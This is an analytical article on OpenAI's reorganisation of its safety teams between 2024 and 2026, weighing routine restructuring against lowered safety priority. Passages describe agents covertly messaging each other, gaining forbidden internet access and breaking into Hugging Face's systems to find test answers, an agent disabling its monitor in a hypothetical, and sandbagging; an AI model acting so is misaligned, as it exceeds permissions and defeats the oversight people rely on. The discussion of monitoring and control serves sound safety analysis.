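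The board's oversight also changed when Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the Safety and Security Committee in September. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He did not intend his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Full automation is the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Scandinaro's new subject is narrower than the old one, but it could therefore soon be the most urgent of the three.

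David Robinson, a senior member of the safety staff, left soon afterwards. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) states that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had written the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture, especially its rush from one launch to the next, more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

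## Does the record fit OpenAI's account of a routine reorganization?

OpenAI said that changes like the February breakup are routine in a fast-moving company, and that the team's members were doing similar work in their new roles. Data Phoenix and Çıtak reported both claims, while Panda reported only the first.

Outsiders would need a list of the team members' new jobs to check OpenAI's claim that they are doing similar work, and OpenAI has not published one. The claim that the reorganization was routine is easier to test, because it implies that OpenAI also often breaks up teams that have nothing to do with safety. If it does, the end of a seven-person team needs no special explanation.

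### One explanation or several?

OpenAI explained its other changes differently:

| Change | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Deeper integration of the work with the research teams |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, October 2024 | None for the dissolution. The company supported Brundage's decision to leave |
| Mission Alignment dissolved, early 2026 | Routine in a fast-moving company, with similar work for the members |
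| Safety teams placed under a vice president of research and safety, July 2026 | An earlier and more direct role for safety in decisions about models and launches |
| Preparedness work divided among senior staff, reported in August 2026 | "Streamlining", according to press reports. Later, deeper integration and a denial that the team had ended |

OpenAI's account contains at least three separate claims. Calling a change routine implies that it needs no particular justification. The integration claim is more ambitious because it implies that safety work will improve. The streamlining claim is about cost and focus. All three could be true of the same change, but evidence for one does not support the others.

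OpenAI seems to have described only the February change as routine. It could not easily have justified that change as a way to integrate the team's work with research, since a team that explains the company's mission has little to gain from working more closely with the people who train models.

By July, OpenAI was describing circumstances that were almost the opposite of routine. In a staff memo that WIRED reporter Zeff saw, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase". OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Brockman also said that the company's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards, according to CTech.

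The word "streamlining" deserves less weight. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) says OpenAI used it to describe "staff cuts" before the company's planned stock market listing, but TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Engadget later apologized for inaccurate information without saying which parts were wrong. It now understands that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's exit as head of Preparedness.

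### What each reading predicts

The alternative to a routine reorganization is that OpenAI lowered the priority of safety, meaning that it gave safety less staff, computing power or influence relative to its other work. The two readings lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | If the change was routine | If safety lost priority |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Staff and computing power follow the work to its new place | They shrink, or grow more slowly than the work |
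| Owners | OpenAI soon names someone responsible for each part of the work | Some parts have no owner |
| Leaders' exits | Safety leaders leave about as often as other leaders | They leave more often, and some blame the company's priorities |
| Other teams | OpenAI breaks up non-safety teams about as often | It breaks up safety teams more often |

Safety budgets would be the best evidence, but they need to be compared with the workload, as Mark Chen's memo shows. If OpenAI released twice as many models with the same number of safety staff, the staff would have half as much time for each model, even though the budget had not changed.

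High turnover among OpenAI's other teams would not settle whether the safety-team dissolutions were routine. A company that wants to concentrate on its main products may break up many teams at once, including safety teams, because it considers all of them secondary. The dissolutions could also be both routine and a sign that safety work had become a lower priority, since a company that reorganizes constantly can use the occasion to drop work it cares about less.

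### The February case

The Mission Alignment team's budget is unknown, but the team had only seven people, so it cannot have been large next to OpenAI's annualized revenue, which CTech put at about $40 billion in August 2026. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have broken up the team to save money, although it may have wanted those people to do other work.

OpenAI did a poor job of naming who would take over the team's work. Achiam took his research on international security with him, and Ball's team later covered some of the same subjects. But OpenAI named nobody to explain the mission to employees, which it described as a central part of the team's job.

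Achiam's path fits a routine reorganization somewhat better. He accepted a new post instead of resigning, made no public complaint about the breakup and testified three months later that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety. He left five months after the announcement, so the new post may have been a polite way to move him aside, but he gave no sign of that.

OpenAI was also changing outside its safety teams. On 3 February 2026, eight days before Platformer's report, TechBriefly (2026) relayed a Financial Times article in which ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who led development of the o1 reasoning model, left in January to try types of research "that are hard to do at OpenAI". His work was not safety research, but his reason for leaving resembles some of the safety staff's complaints.

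Mission Alignment also had no obvious short-term product. The most likely explanation for its breakup is that OpenAI was concentrating on ChatGPT at the expense of several groups, including this one. That would make the breakup fairly ordinary for OpenAI at the time, but it wouldn't show that the team's work continued.

### The other cases

The same test gives different results for the other changes:

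| Case | Staff and computing power | Owner of the work | Leaders | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Reportedly far below the pledge. **Unknown** after the dissolution | Schulman, who left by late August 2024 | Both left, and Leike blamed the company's priorities | Lower priority |
| AGI Readiness | **Unknown** | Named for the economic research and some projects. **Unknown** for the rest | Brundage left without accusing the company | Unclear |
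| July 2026 merger | **Unknown** | Glaese, with Jain under her | Heidecke left. His reason is **unknown** | Routine |
| Preparedness | More monitoring from August. Staffing **unknown** | Jain, with three leaders whom OpenAI did not name | Scandinaro moved to a narrower subject | Unclear |

Superalignment is the only case with much evidence about resources, and that evidence goes against OpenAI. It would be inaccurate to call the team's end "routine", and OpenAI did not call it that at the time.

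The July merger reflects better on OpenAI. According to Zeff, Glaese was already head of alignment when she took over the safety teams, so OpenAI did not put them under someone mainly concerned with selling products. It also added "safety" to the title of a senior research executive, which could give safety more influence if Glaese uses her position that way.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI lost or moved most of its publicly known safety leaders within about six weeks. According to Axios, Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, though it is unclear whether she still held that post. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Heidecke and Achiam were leaving too, and Scandinaro changed jobs. Even a company that valued their work highly would have found it hard to continue all of it with so many leaders leaving or changing roles.

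### The arithmetic of team lifetimes

Superalignment lasted a little over 10 months, from 5 July 2023 to 17 May 2024. Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months, counting from 25 September 2024, when Altman announced Achiam's appointment, to the weeks before Platformer reported the breakup. If Preparedness ended in July 2026, it lasted about 33 months from its start in October 2023, or about 31 if it started in December 2023, the date Obsolete gives. The start date of AGI Readiness is unknown.

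The average of 10, 16 and 33 months is just under 20 months. This probably understates how long OpenAI's safety teams usually last, because it includes only teams that ended or may have ended.

A fairer method also counts the time of teams that survived. Safety Systems has existed for at least 36 months. The four teams then total 10 + 16 + 33 + 36 = 95 months, with three endings, or one for every 32 months. If OpenAI is right that Preparedness still exists, it has lasted about 37 months rather than 33, and the total is 99 months with two endings, or one for every 50 months. Including AGI Readiness would probably raise the rate of endings, and including the Alignment research team would lower it.

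Neither figure means much without the same figure for the rest of the company. OpenAI does not publish how many teams it has or closes, so the numbers in this example are invented. If OpenAI has 40 other teams, they add up to 480 team-months a year. If 15 of them end in a year, that is also one ending for every 32 team-months, the same rate as for safety teams. If only three end, the rate is one for every 160 team-months, and safety teams are ending five times as often.

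Even with the real numbers, three endings would be very few from which to estimate a rate. If teams end at random at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for three endings in 95 months runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 endings, or from one every 150 months or so to one every 11 months. Superalignment's short life is still striking, but mainly because OpenAI had given it a four-year goal.

### Reorganizations outside the safety teams

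Without a rate, we can only compare individual cases. An early case is the Model Behavior team, which shaped how ChatGPT talks to people. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, Mark Chen told staff in August 2025 that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start OAI Labs, a small research group that would invent new ways for people to work with AI.

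The comparison is imperfect because the team did some safety work in the broad sense. KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs* credits it with reducing political bias and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. But the team's subject was clearly important to OpenAI. Users were complaining that GPT-5 was too cold, and a lawsuit filed that month alleged that GPT-4o had failed to push back on a teenager's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI can evidently move a team into a larger one while still considering its subject important.

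Jang's path also resembles Achiam's. Both moved from a small team to a new, experimental job at OpenAI, then left the company within a year. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) lists Jang among the leaders who departed between April and mid-July 2026. The main difference is that OpenAI confirmed where the Model Behavior researchers went and who would manage them, but didn't confirm either for the members of Mission Alignment.

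The breakup of OpenAI for Science, which built AI tools for scientists, fits the integration argument more closely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that the group's head, Kevin Weil, announced his departure on 17 April 2026. OpenAI divided the group among other research teams and moved its science tool, Prism, and the people who made it to the coding product Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. A spokesperson said the company was placing the work closer to its core model, product and infrastructure teams, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Leaders Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles Leave as Company Narrows Focus*. OpenAI had given nearly the same explanation for dissolving its Superalignment team.

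So OpenAI does not use the integration argument only for safety teams. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counts OpenAI for Science among the "side quests" that the company was shutting down, along with its video app Sora. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, had told staff in March not to be distracted by such projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The science group seems to have lost priority even as OpenAI spoke of bringing the group's work closer to the core. The same could be true of a safety team, so the explanation is poor evidence either way.

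OpenAI also reorganized the teams behind its most important products. In May 2026, Brockman merged the teams for ChatGPT, Codex and the service that developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes a memo in which he promised to invest in "a single agentic platform". The Decoder reported that the head of Codex would lead the central team and the former head of ChatGPT would move to the enterprise division. This merger is not a reason to think that OpenAI had lost interest in ChatGPT.

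The reorganization of OpenAI's data center work is perhaps the best parallel for the company's account. Chris Malone, who ran the data centers, left in August 2026 after 17 months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI had already divided his job among at least three people. The company, which reportedly aims to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, said it had restructured its infrastructure group to keep up with "the scale and pace of our work". It gave a very similar explanation for the Mission Alignment breakup in February. For the data centers, however, the names of the three new owners are public.

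Executive turnover was similarly broad. 智东西 counted at least 11 senior leaders who left between April and mid-July, from areas including video, data centers and sales to businesses. At least two, Heidecke and Achiam, came from safety. Business Insider had counted 13 departures for the year by late August, and TechRadar wrote that Malone's was the fourteenth.

Whether two safety leaders out of 11 departures is a lot depends on how many senior safety leaders OpenAI had. Suppose it had 50 senior leaders. If five of them worked on safety, 40% of the safety leaders would have left, compared with 20% of the others. If ten did, the shares would be 20% and about 23%. OpenAI has not published a list of its senior safety leaders, and people would disagree about who belongs on it.

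The reported reasons for the exits also vary. One source told Axios that the departures were a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership", while Simo left for health reasons. TechRadar reported that Brockman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's prominence means "every departure gets scrutinized".

Together, these cases make it quite believable that breaking up a small team was not unusual at OpenAI in early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2024, because all of them date from August 2025 or later. OpenAI may have dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness for more specific reasons and started reorganizing routinely only afterward.

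### Which safety work continued?

Staffing figures would help most, but they are scarce. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune that the number of AGI safety researchers had roughly halved. That estimate covers the end of Superalignment but none of the later dissolutions. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

OpenAI's published work is easier to follow. It started its alignment research blog in December 2025, and on 6 April 2026 it launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company, according to TNW. It also kept publishing safety findings about new models, including unfavourable findings. Zeff wrote that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it disclosed that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour. None of this shows how many people did the work. There is no evidence that the fellowship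 partly replaced employees, though a fellowship can do so.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. By then, OpenAI had invested substantially in monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. It monitored many of its frontier training runs and a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents.

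OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests where the incident happened. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. So the company had working safeguards, but had put them mainly where customers and employees used its models.

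People also missed early warnings. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was. Preparedness still had its own head at the time, so the reorganization that the Financial Times later reported cannot have caused this failure.

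After the incident, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which addresses a specific cause of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198.

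These measures delayed OpenAI's most advanced research at considerable cost, which is hard to reconcile with a company that no longer cared about safety. They are weaker evidence of its normal priorities, because almost any company would act after such an incident. OpenAI also did not disclose how many people it moved or for how long.

### Altman's explanation

Altman has given a more personal reason for the departures of safety researchers. In a New Yorker profile, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much of the "traditional A.I.-safety stuff", as quoted in The Decoder's April 2026 article *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

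He was talking about people leaving, so the remark does not explain why OpenAI broke up any particular team. It fits Leike's departure better than some others, because Leike had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. It fits less well with Brundage, who called his position essentially his dream job, and Achiam, who defended the company in court a month after the profile appeared. Still, he has the most influence over OpenAI's priorities, and his remark suggests a difference of outlook that an account of routine reorganizations leaves out.

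Altman did not define "traditional" in the quoted remark, but the word probably covers the concern that people could lose control of future AI, which was Superalignment's subject. The Decoder connects the remark with his changing views on releasing models. In 2019, Altman warned against publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and a few years later he made far more capable models available to everyone for free. Critics can call this a broken commitment, while Altman could answer that experience had shown the earlier fears to be exaggerated. He told the magazine that things in his field "change extremely quickly".

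If he meant long-term safety research, his remark suggests that OpenAI may have shifted its priorities from work on the distant future to testing and monitoring present models, rather than lowering the priority of safety in general. The three teams it is known to have dissolved all focused on more advanced future AI or its effects on society, while Safety Systems, which protects models in use, survived. But two moves in the summer of 2026 don't fit this pattern. OpenAI hired Ball to study how AI will change political institutions and moved Scandinaro to work on the consequences of AI that improves itself.

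## How did the press and critics read the breakup?

Journalists and critics read the end of the Mission Alignment team in three ways. Panda described it as the loss of another safety team. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies how nonprofits answer for their missions, took it as one of several signs that OpenAI was putting profit above safety. Outlets that repeated OpenAI's description of the team as a support function presented the breakup as a minor change to a communications group. Readers' views probably depended on which article they saw, because the published description of the team changed within about a day.

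### How the story changed in retelling

Platformer published the first report on 11 February and did not call Mission Alignment a safety team or connect it with Superalignment. TechCrunch, Data Phoenix and Panda repeated the story but left out the Platformer columnist's disclosure of a personal tie to Anthropic. The omission did little harm, because Platformer had described the team more cautiously than most later outlets did.

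TechCrunch published its own story the same day, and a copy of the first version survives. In that version of *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) called the group OpenAI's "internal unit dedicated to working on alignment". To show what the group did, Ropek quoted a post from OpenAI's alignment research blog and a job advert, but both were about the separate Alignment research team. The story also called Achiam the former head of "OpenAI's Alignment team". Later coverage used matching phrases because TechCrunch had confused the two teams and other outlets repeated the mistake.

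Panda's article the next day added two smaller errors. It quoted "routine reorganisation" as OpenAI's words, but Ropek had only paraphrased a spokesperson, so the best-known phrase from the affair may be a journalist's. It also credited Platformer with the figure of six or seven employees, which came from TechCrunch. Platformer had written seven.

TechCrunch then rewrote its opening to say that the team communicated the mission, as the text on Ftrain shows. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua relayed a later version in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, which quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as adding that this activity "is now integrated into the work of the entire company". The quote was probably translated from English into another language and back, so its exact wording is unreliable. But the claim is the closest OpenAI came to explaining who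 would do the team's job.

Platformer had written that OpenAI created the team "to promote" its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, said the team's purpose was to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone. This wording made the team's seven members responsible for achieving the mission, not just promoting it.

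The claim that Mission Alignment succeeded Superalignment appeared in July, when reporters covering Heidecke's departure revisited the earlier cases. TNW stated it as fact. Gizmodo wrote that the team "seems to have been" the successor, and its writer warned that some details might be missing. Neither gave a source. The idea may come from the first version of Ropek's article, which described Mission Alignment as an alignment unit and ended with a paragraph about Superalignment. The only team that Mission Alignment is recorded as inheriting from is AGI Readiness. In August, CTech mistakenly described Mission Alignment as a predecessor of Preparedness, also without giving a source.

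In July, 吕 claimed, without giving a source, that Achiam had lost a right to review products before launch. Ropek, Data Phoenix, Panda and dev.ua had all described his change of job in February, and none mentioned such a right. Losing it would have been the most newsworthy part of the story, so the omission is evidence against the claim, though it doesn't disprove it.

### Another safety team gone

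The argument that OpenAI was abandoning safety one team at a time predates the Mission Alignment team. Five days after Leike's resignation posts in May 2024, Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI's loss of interest in catastrophic risk best explained the end of Superalignment. Salib reasoned that if the departing researchers believed AI could kill everyone, then working at the leading AI company was perhaps the best job in the world for preventing it. They would therefore have left only if the company had stopped supporting the work.

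Salib also rejected the explanation that OpenAI was closing a division it no longer needed, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable.

*End of an Era*, an essay on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, extended the argument that October. It grouped the end of AGI Readiness with the end of Superalignment and Madry's removal from Preparedness, and called Brundage's exit "yet another sign" that the old OpenAI was dead. By February 2026 this series was familiar enough for Panda to add Mission Alignment to it in a single paragraph. TNW discussed the series in July under the heading "A pattern of disbandments". Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its timeline included Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year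 after Brundage. Most accounts omit her exit.

The evidence for this reading is fairly strong. OpenAI closed three safety-oriented teams in about 21 months, and each time it moved the remaining staff into other groups without publishing a full list of who went where. According to TNW, Leike, who saw the first closure from inside the company, told the Financial Times in August 2026 that OpenAI was still ignoring safety in favour of products.

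But Salib's reasoning does not apply to the February breakup. It relied on experts giving up jobs that mattered to them, and nobody is known to have resigned over this breakup. Achiam took a new post, and OpenAI said that his colleagues were doing similar work. The team had also not done the kind of research that Salib worried about losing. Mission Alignment is one of the teams OpenAI closed, but its closure is much weaker evidence than Superalignment's about whether the company still worked on controlling advanced AI.

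However, Achiam's lack of public complaint is only modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. *End of an Era* points out that even unhappy safety staff have a reason to keep quiet, because criticising the company may deter other careful people from working there, and the company could become more dangerous. The essay was about Brundage, but the same reason could apply to Achiam.

Gizmodo offered a generous explanation for the events in its timeline, which is that the industry is young and the points at which a product needs a safety check may keep moving as OpenAI learns how to build it. Gizmodo admitted that it had no direct evidence that OpenAI had pushed Heidecke out to speed up its launches. Direct evidence of that motive is also missing for Achiam and the February breakup.

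### The mission and commercial pressure

Ebrahim's argument is about what OpenAI promises and who can hold it to those promises, so it doesn't depend on whether Mission Alignment did safety research. While reading the OpenAI nonprofit's tax return for 2024, he noticed that the company had rewritten its mission. In the previous return, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new one, it was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely" or the promise about money.

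Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, explains that the tax authority can use a nonprofit's stated mission to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Ebrahim also pointed to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit with 26% of the business and let investors hold shares without a cap on profits. He mentioned in one sentence, credited to Platformer, that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. In his view, these changes "explicitly signal" that profits now ranked above the safety of OpenAI's products.

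The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement became a February story only because people noticed it then. The tax return that omitted the word had been public since November 2025, and it covered the year in which Altman gave Achiam his post. Willison published his history of the wording on 13 February, two days after Platformer's report, and Gioino (2026) covered the change for Fortune on 23 February in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. OpenAI changed the wording and broke up the team at different times, and no published evidence shows that one decision led to the other.

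Gioino's article also overstates the change by claiming that "safely" was in every earlier return. The texts it prints show the word only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, while those for 2016 to 2021 referred to "safe" AI technology. The accurate version is still unflattering, because the return for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety. The headline also counts six changes, but the article lists six wordings, which means there were five changes.

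OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal", and it continues to mention safety when it explains the mission on its website. Ebrahim listed other points in the company's favour:

- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release.
- On safety and security, the board of the business may consider only the mission.
- The nonprofit appoints that whole board.

He was not reassured, because all but one of the directors sat on both boards and would be supervising themselves. That worry is fair, but he was wrong to write that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, because he confused owning shares with having the power to choose directors.

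Tangermann connected the breakup with the resignation of Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she resigned on Monday 9 February, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times that Wednesday. She feared that OpenAI would slowly weaken its own rules, as she thought Facebook had done, while holding a record of what users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, though she did not consider advertising immoral.

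She resigned two days before Platformer's report, although Tangermann wrote that her departure came "on the heels of" it. OpenAI had probably already broken up the team when she resigned. The passages that Tangermann and Edwards quote from her essay do not mention Mission Alignment. The two events are related in subject, since a team responsible for the mission might well have had an opinion on advertisements, but nobody has shown that it gave one.

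The breakup also became news in a week when several AI researchers left their jobs with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on the Monday Hitzig resigned. CNN (2026) described a wave of staff "loudly ringing the alarm bell", and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported similar warnings at several companies. This made the Mission Alignment story look more like a protest than it was. Tangermann noted that two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI had also left that week without mentioning safety.

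By July, unnamed people in the industry were telling 吕 that OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing were eroding its early ideals. Achiam had just announced his departure, and 吕 presented it as part of this change, though Achiam had not given that as a reason.

If the breakup removed an important internal voice, staff should have found it harder to object afterwards. The best evidence comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, and it favours the company for the months after February. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that until the week of their dismissal employees could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They also wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed that summer's petition on pacing AI development. They addressed the letter partly to a "Mission Advisory Council" responsible for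 overseeing safety, so Achiam's team was apparently not the only group at OpenAI named for its mission.

The three were defending their own conduct, so they had a reason to describe earlier norms as open. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and they feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, OpenAI's internal debate suffered badly in October, eight months after the breakup. The letter does not mention Mission Alignment.

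### A change to a communications group

OpenAI described the team's work as public communication about the mission, and an event from before the breakup, when the company had no closure to defend, gives that description some support. After its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI held an event for its Forum of outside experts. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Achiam, as Head of Mission Alignment, explained there what the restructuring meant for the company's future.

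The event counts somewhat against the idea that Achiam's team resisted commercial pressure. In public, at least, he was helping to explain the same restructuring that Ebrahim considered a failure of governance. He may have argued for changes in private and still defended the result, but there is no published example of the team opposing a commercial decision.

On this reading, the breakup was a small loss. Companies often have every manager explain the company's purpose instead of giving that job to a dedicated group, and seven people could not have done all of it in a company that by then employed thousands.

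OpenAI's statement in dev.ua covers only the work of explaining the mission, but Altman had originally given Achiam a wider job. If the task of asking whether decisions serve the mission is spread across everyone, nobody may do it. Data Phoenix raised the same doubt in February, writing that the team's purpose might "sound superficial" at first glance.

OpenAI's reading is probably right about most of the team's visible work, but less convincing about Achiam's own access to Altman.

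### What former staff told the court

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, made some of these complaints under oath on 7 May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified that OpenAI had been "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and had become more like a product company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She also thought that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced.

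Local News Matters reported Campbell's view that without the kind of work her team did, it "would be difficult to achieve the mission". OpenAI could answer that some of her team's projects had gone to Mission Alignment, but it had closed that team too by the time of the trial. Campbell does not discuss the February breakup in either news report. It happened more than a year after she left.

Some press reports get dates wrong. Local News Matters writes that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but the company had already done so in May of that year. TechCrunch writes that she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021, but she first worked on safety policies for OpenAI's developer platform and moved to Brundage's group later.

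Campbell's most concrete example was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to set firm precedents before models became more powerful. OpenAI therefore had a separate body for reviewing releases before Mission Alignment existed, which makes the story that Achiam lost review power a little less likely.

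Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to build AGI. She also said that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The answers are consistent if OpenAI could help AGI benefit humanity without building it. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This admission was useful against Musk, who founded xAI, but it doesn't address her complaint that OpenAI had changed.

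The jury also saw recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a director who resigned after Altman's reinstatement. She said the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it, and she called it "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive. Her criticism also applies to Mission Alignment, though she wasn't discussing it, because Achiam's influence seems to have depended on whether Altman listened.

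Piedmont Exedra reported that Achiam, who testified for the other side the following week, also praised Altman and Brockman for working hard. In The Verge's live coverage, Lopatto quoted him calling the futurist job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission", so he at least did not present the end of his team as the end of that work.

The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle which former employee described the company more accurately, because the jurors had to decide whether OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, not whether the company had treated its safety teams well.

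Campaign groups appear to have given the breakup little attention. The coalition of California nonprofits that Ebrahim cites wanted OpenAI to transfer all its assets to an independent nonprofit, a far larger demand than restoring one team.

### How many safety teams has OpenAI dissolved?

The answer depends on what counts as a safety team and on whether Preparedness still exists, which OpenAI says it does:

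| What counts as a safety team | Teams whose end is undisputed | Count | Count if Preparedness has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team that researches how to control AI or tests models for danger | Superalignment | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus a team that advises on the risks of advanced AI | Superalignment, AGI Readiness | 2 | 3 |
| Any team whose stated purpose concerns AI's risks or social effects | Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment | 3 | 4 |

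The press counts do not all fit the same row. TNW's July list matches the broadest definition and its August list matches the middle one, but TNW did not explain the change. Both lists have three teams, so a reader might think nothing happened between July and August.

In February, Panda and Data Phoenix put the number of dissolved teams at two, which matches none of the rows. It is hard to think of a definition that would count a team that explained the mission but not one that advised the board on AGI. Both writers most likely followed TechCrunch, where Ropek mentioned only Superalignment as an earlier case. Gizmodo also called the February breakup the "second dissolution", although its timeline includes Brundage's departure from AGI Readiness.

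None of these totals should include reorganizations that left a team in existence. TNW called the July 2026 merger the second time "in less than two years" that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader. If the first time was the end of Superalignment, the gap was 26 months. Safety Systems, the main organization in the merger, kept its name and got a new head.

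## Does it matter whether safety work has its own team?

Having a separate safety team probably matters less than who its leader reports to and whether anyone can stop a release. A company can change one of these without changing the others. In the July 2026 merger, for example, OpenAI kept Safety Systems as a team and put it under a research executive, but it announced no change in who could stop a release.

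### The case for embedding

Safety staff who work alongside researchers can fix problems during training, while a reviewer who arrives shortly before launch can only report them. They can also influence decisions before training starts. If researchers want to use a cheaper method that would make the model's reasoning impossible to follow, a safety researcher in their group can argue for one that keeps it readable before the company spends money on training.

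People inside a research group also see failed runs, half-trained versions and odd results that never reach a formal report. A separate team sees these only if someone passes them on. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), a paper on how AI companies could organize risk management, repeats a warning from other industries that reviewers may not realize they see only what the people under review choose to show them. Adler had a similar problem on the AGI Readiness team, where he sometimes could not tell which models were coming.

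The Hugging Face break-in is the best recent argument for early access to models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble began long before outsiders usually test a model, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, wanted early access for itself, but the timing still supports its argument. It proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies but be employed by someone else, so that they could get the benefits of being close to the research without reporting to the head of research.

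### The case for a standalone team

A team with its own budget can keep working on a slow problem while everyone else prepares a launch. In a mixed group, a manager can borrow a safety researcher for two weeks to help with a late product, then keep extending that time. But having a separate team does not guarantee resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two senior leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it reportedly received only a small part of that computing power.

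A separate team can also look at all the risks together, which helps with problems such as sandbagging that can distort several kinds of test at once. Schuett describes a more ordinary gap, in which two teams each assume the other is handling a risk.

The last argument for a separate team is that, without one, a researcher who thinks a launch should wait may have to say so to the manager who promised the launch date and who writes the researcher's performance review. TNW reported a related view from critics of the July merger, that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. The critics are probably right, but that leverage depends mainly on whom the team's head reports to. If the head of a separate safety team reports to the executive in charge of the launch, they will have the same awkward conversation with that executive.

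### A disputed launch under four arrangements

A hypothetical AI company plans to release a coding agent on Thursday. On Monday, a tester finds that in 3 of 200 long test runs the agent switched off the program that was monitoring it. The head of research thinks a badly written test caused this. Checking would take three weeks, and a competitor is about to release a similar product.

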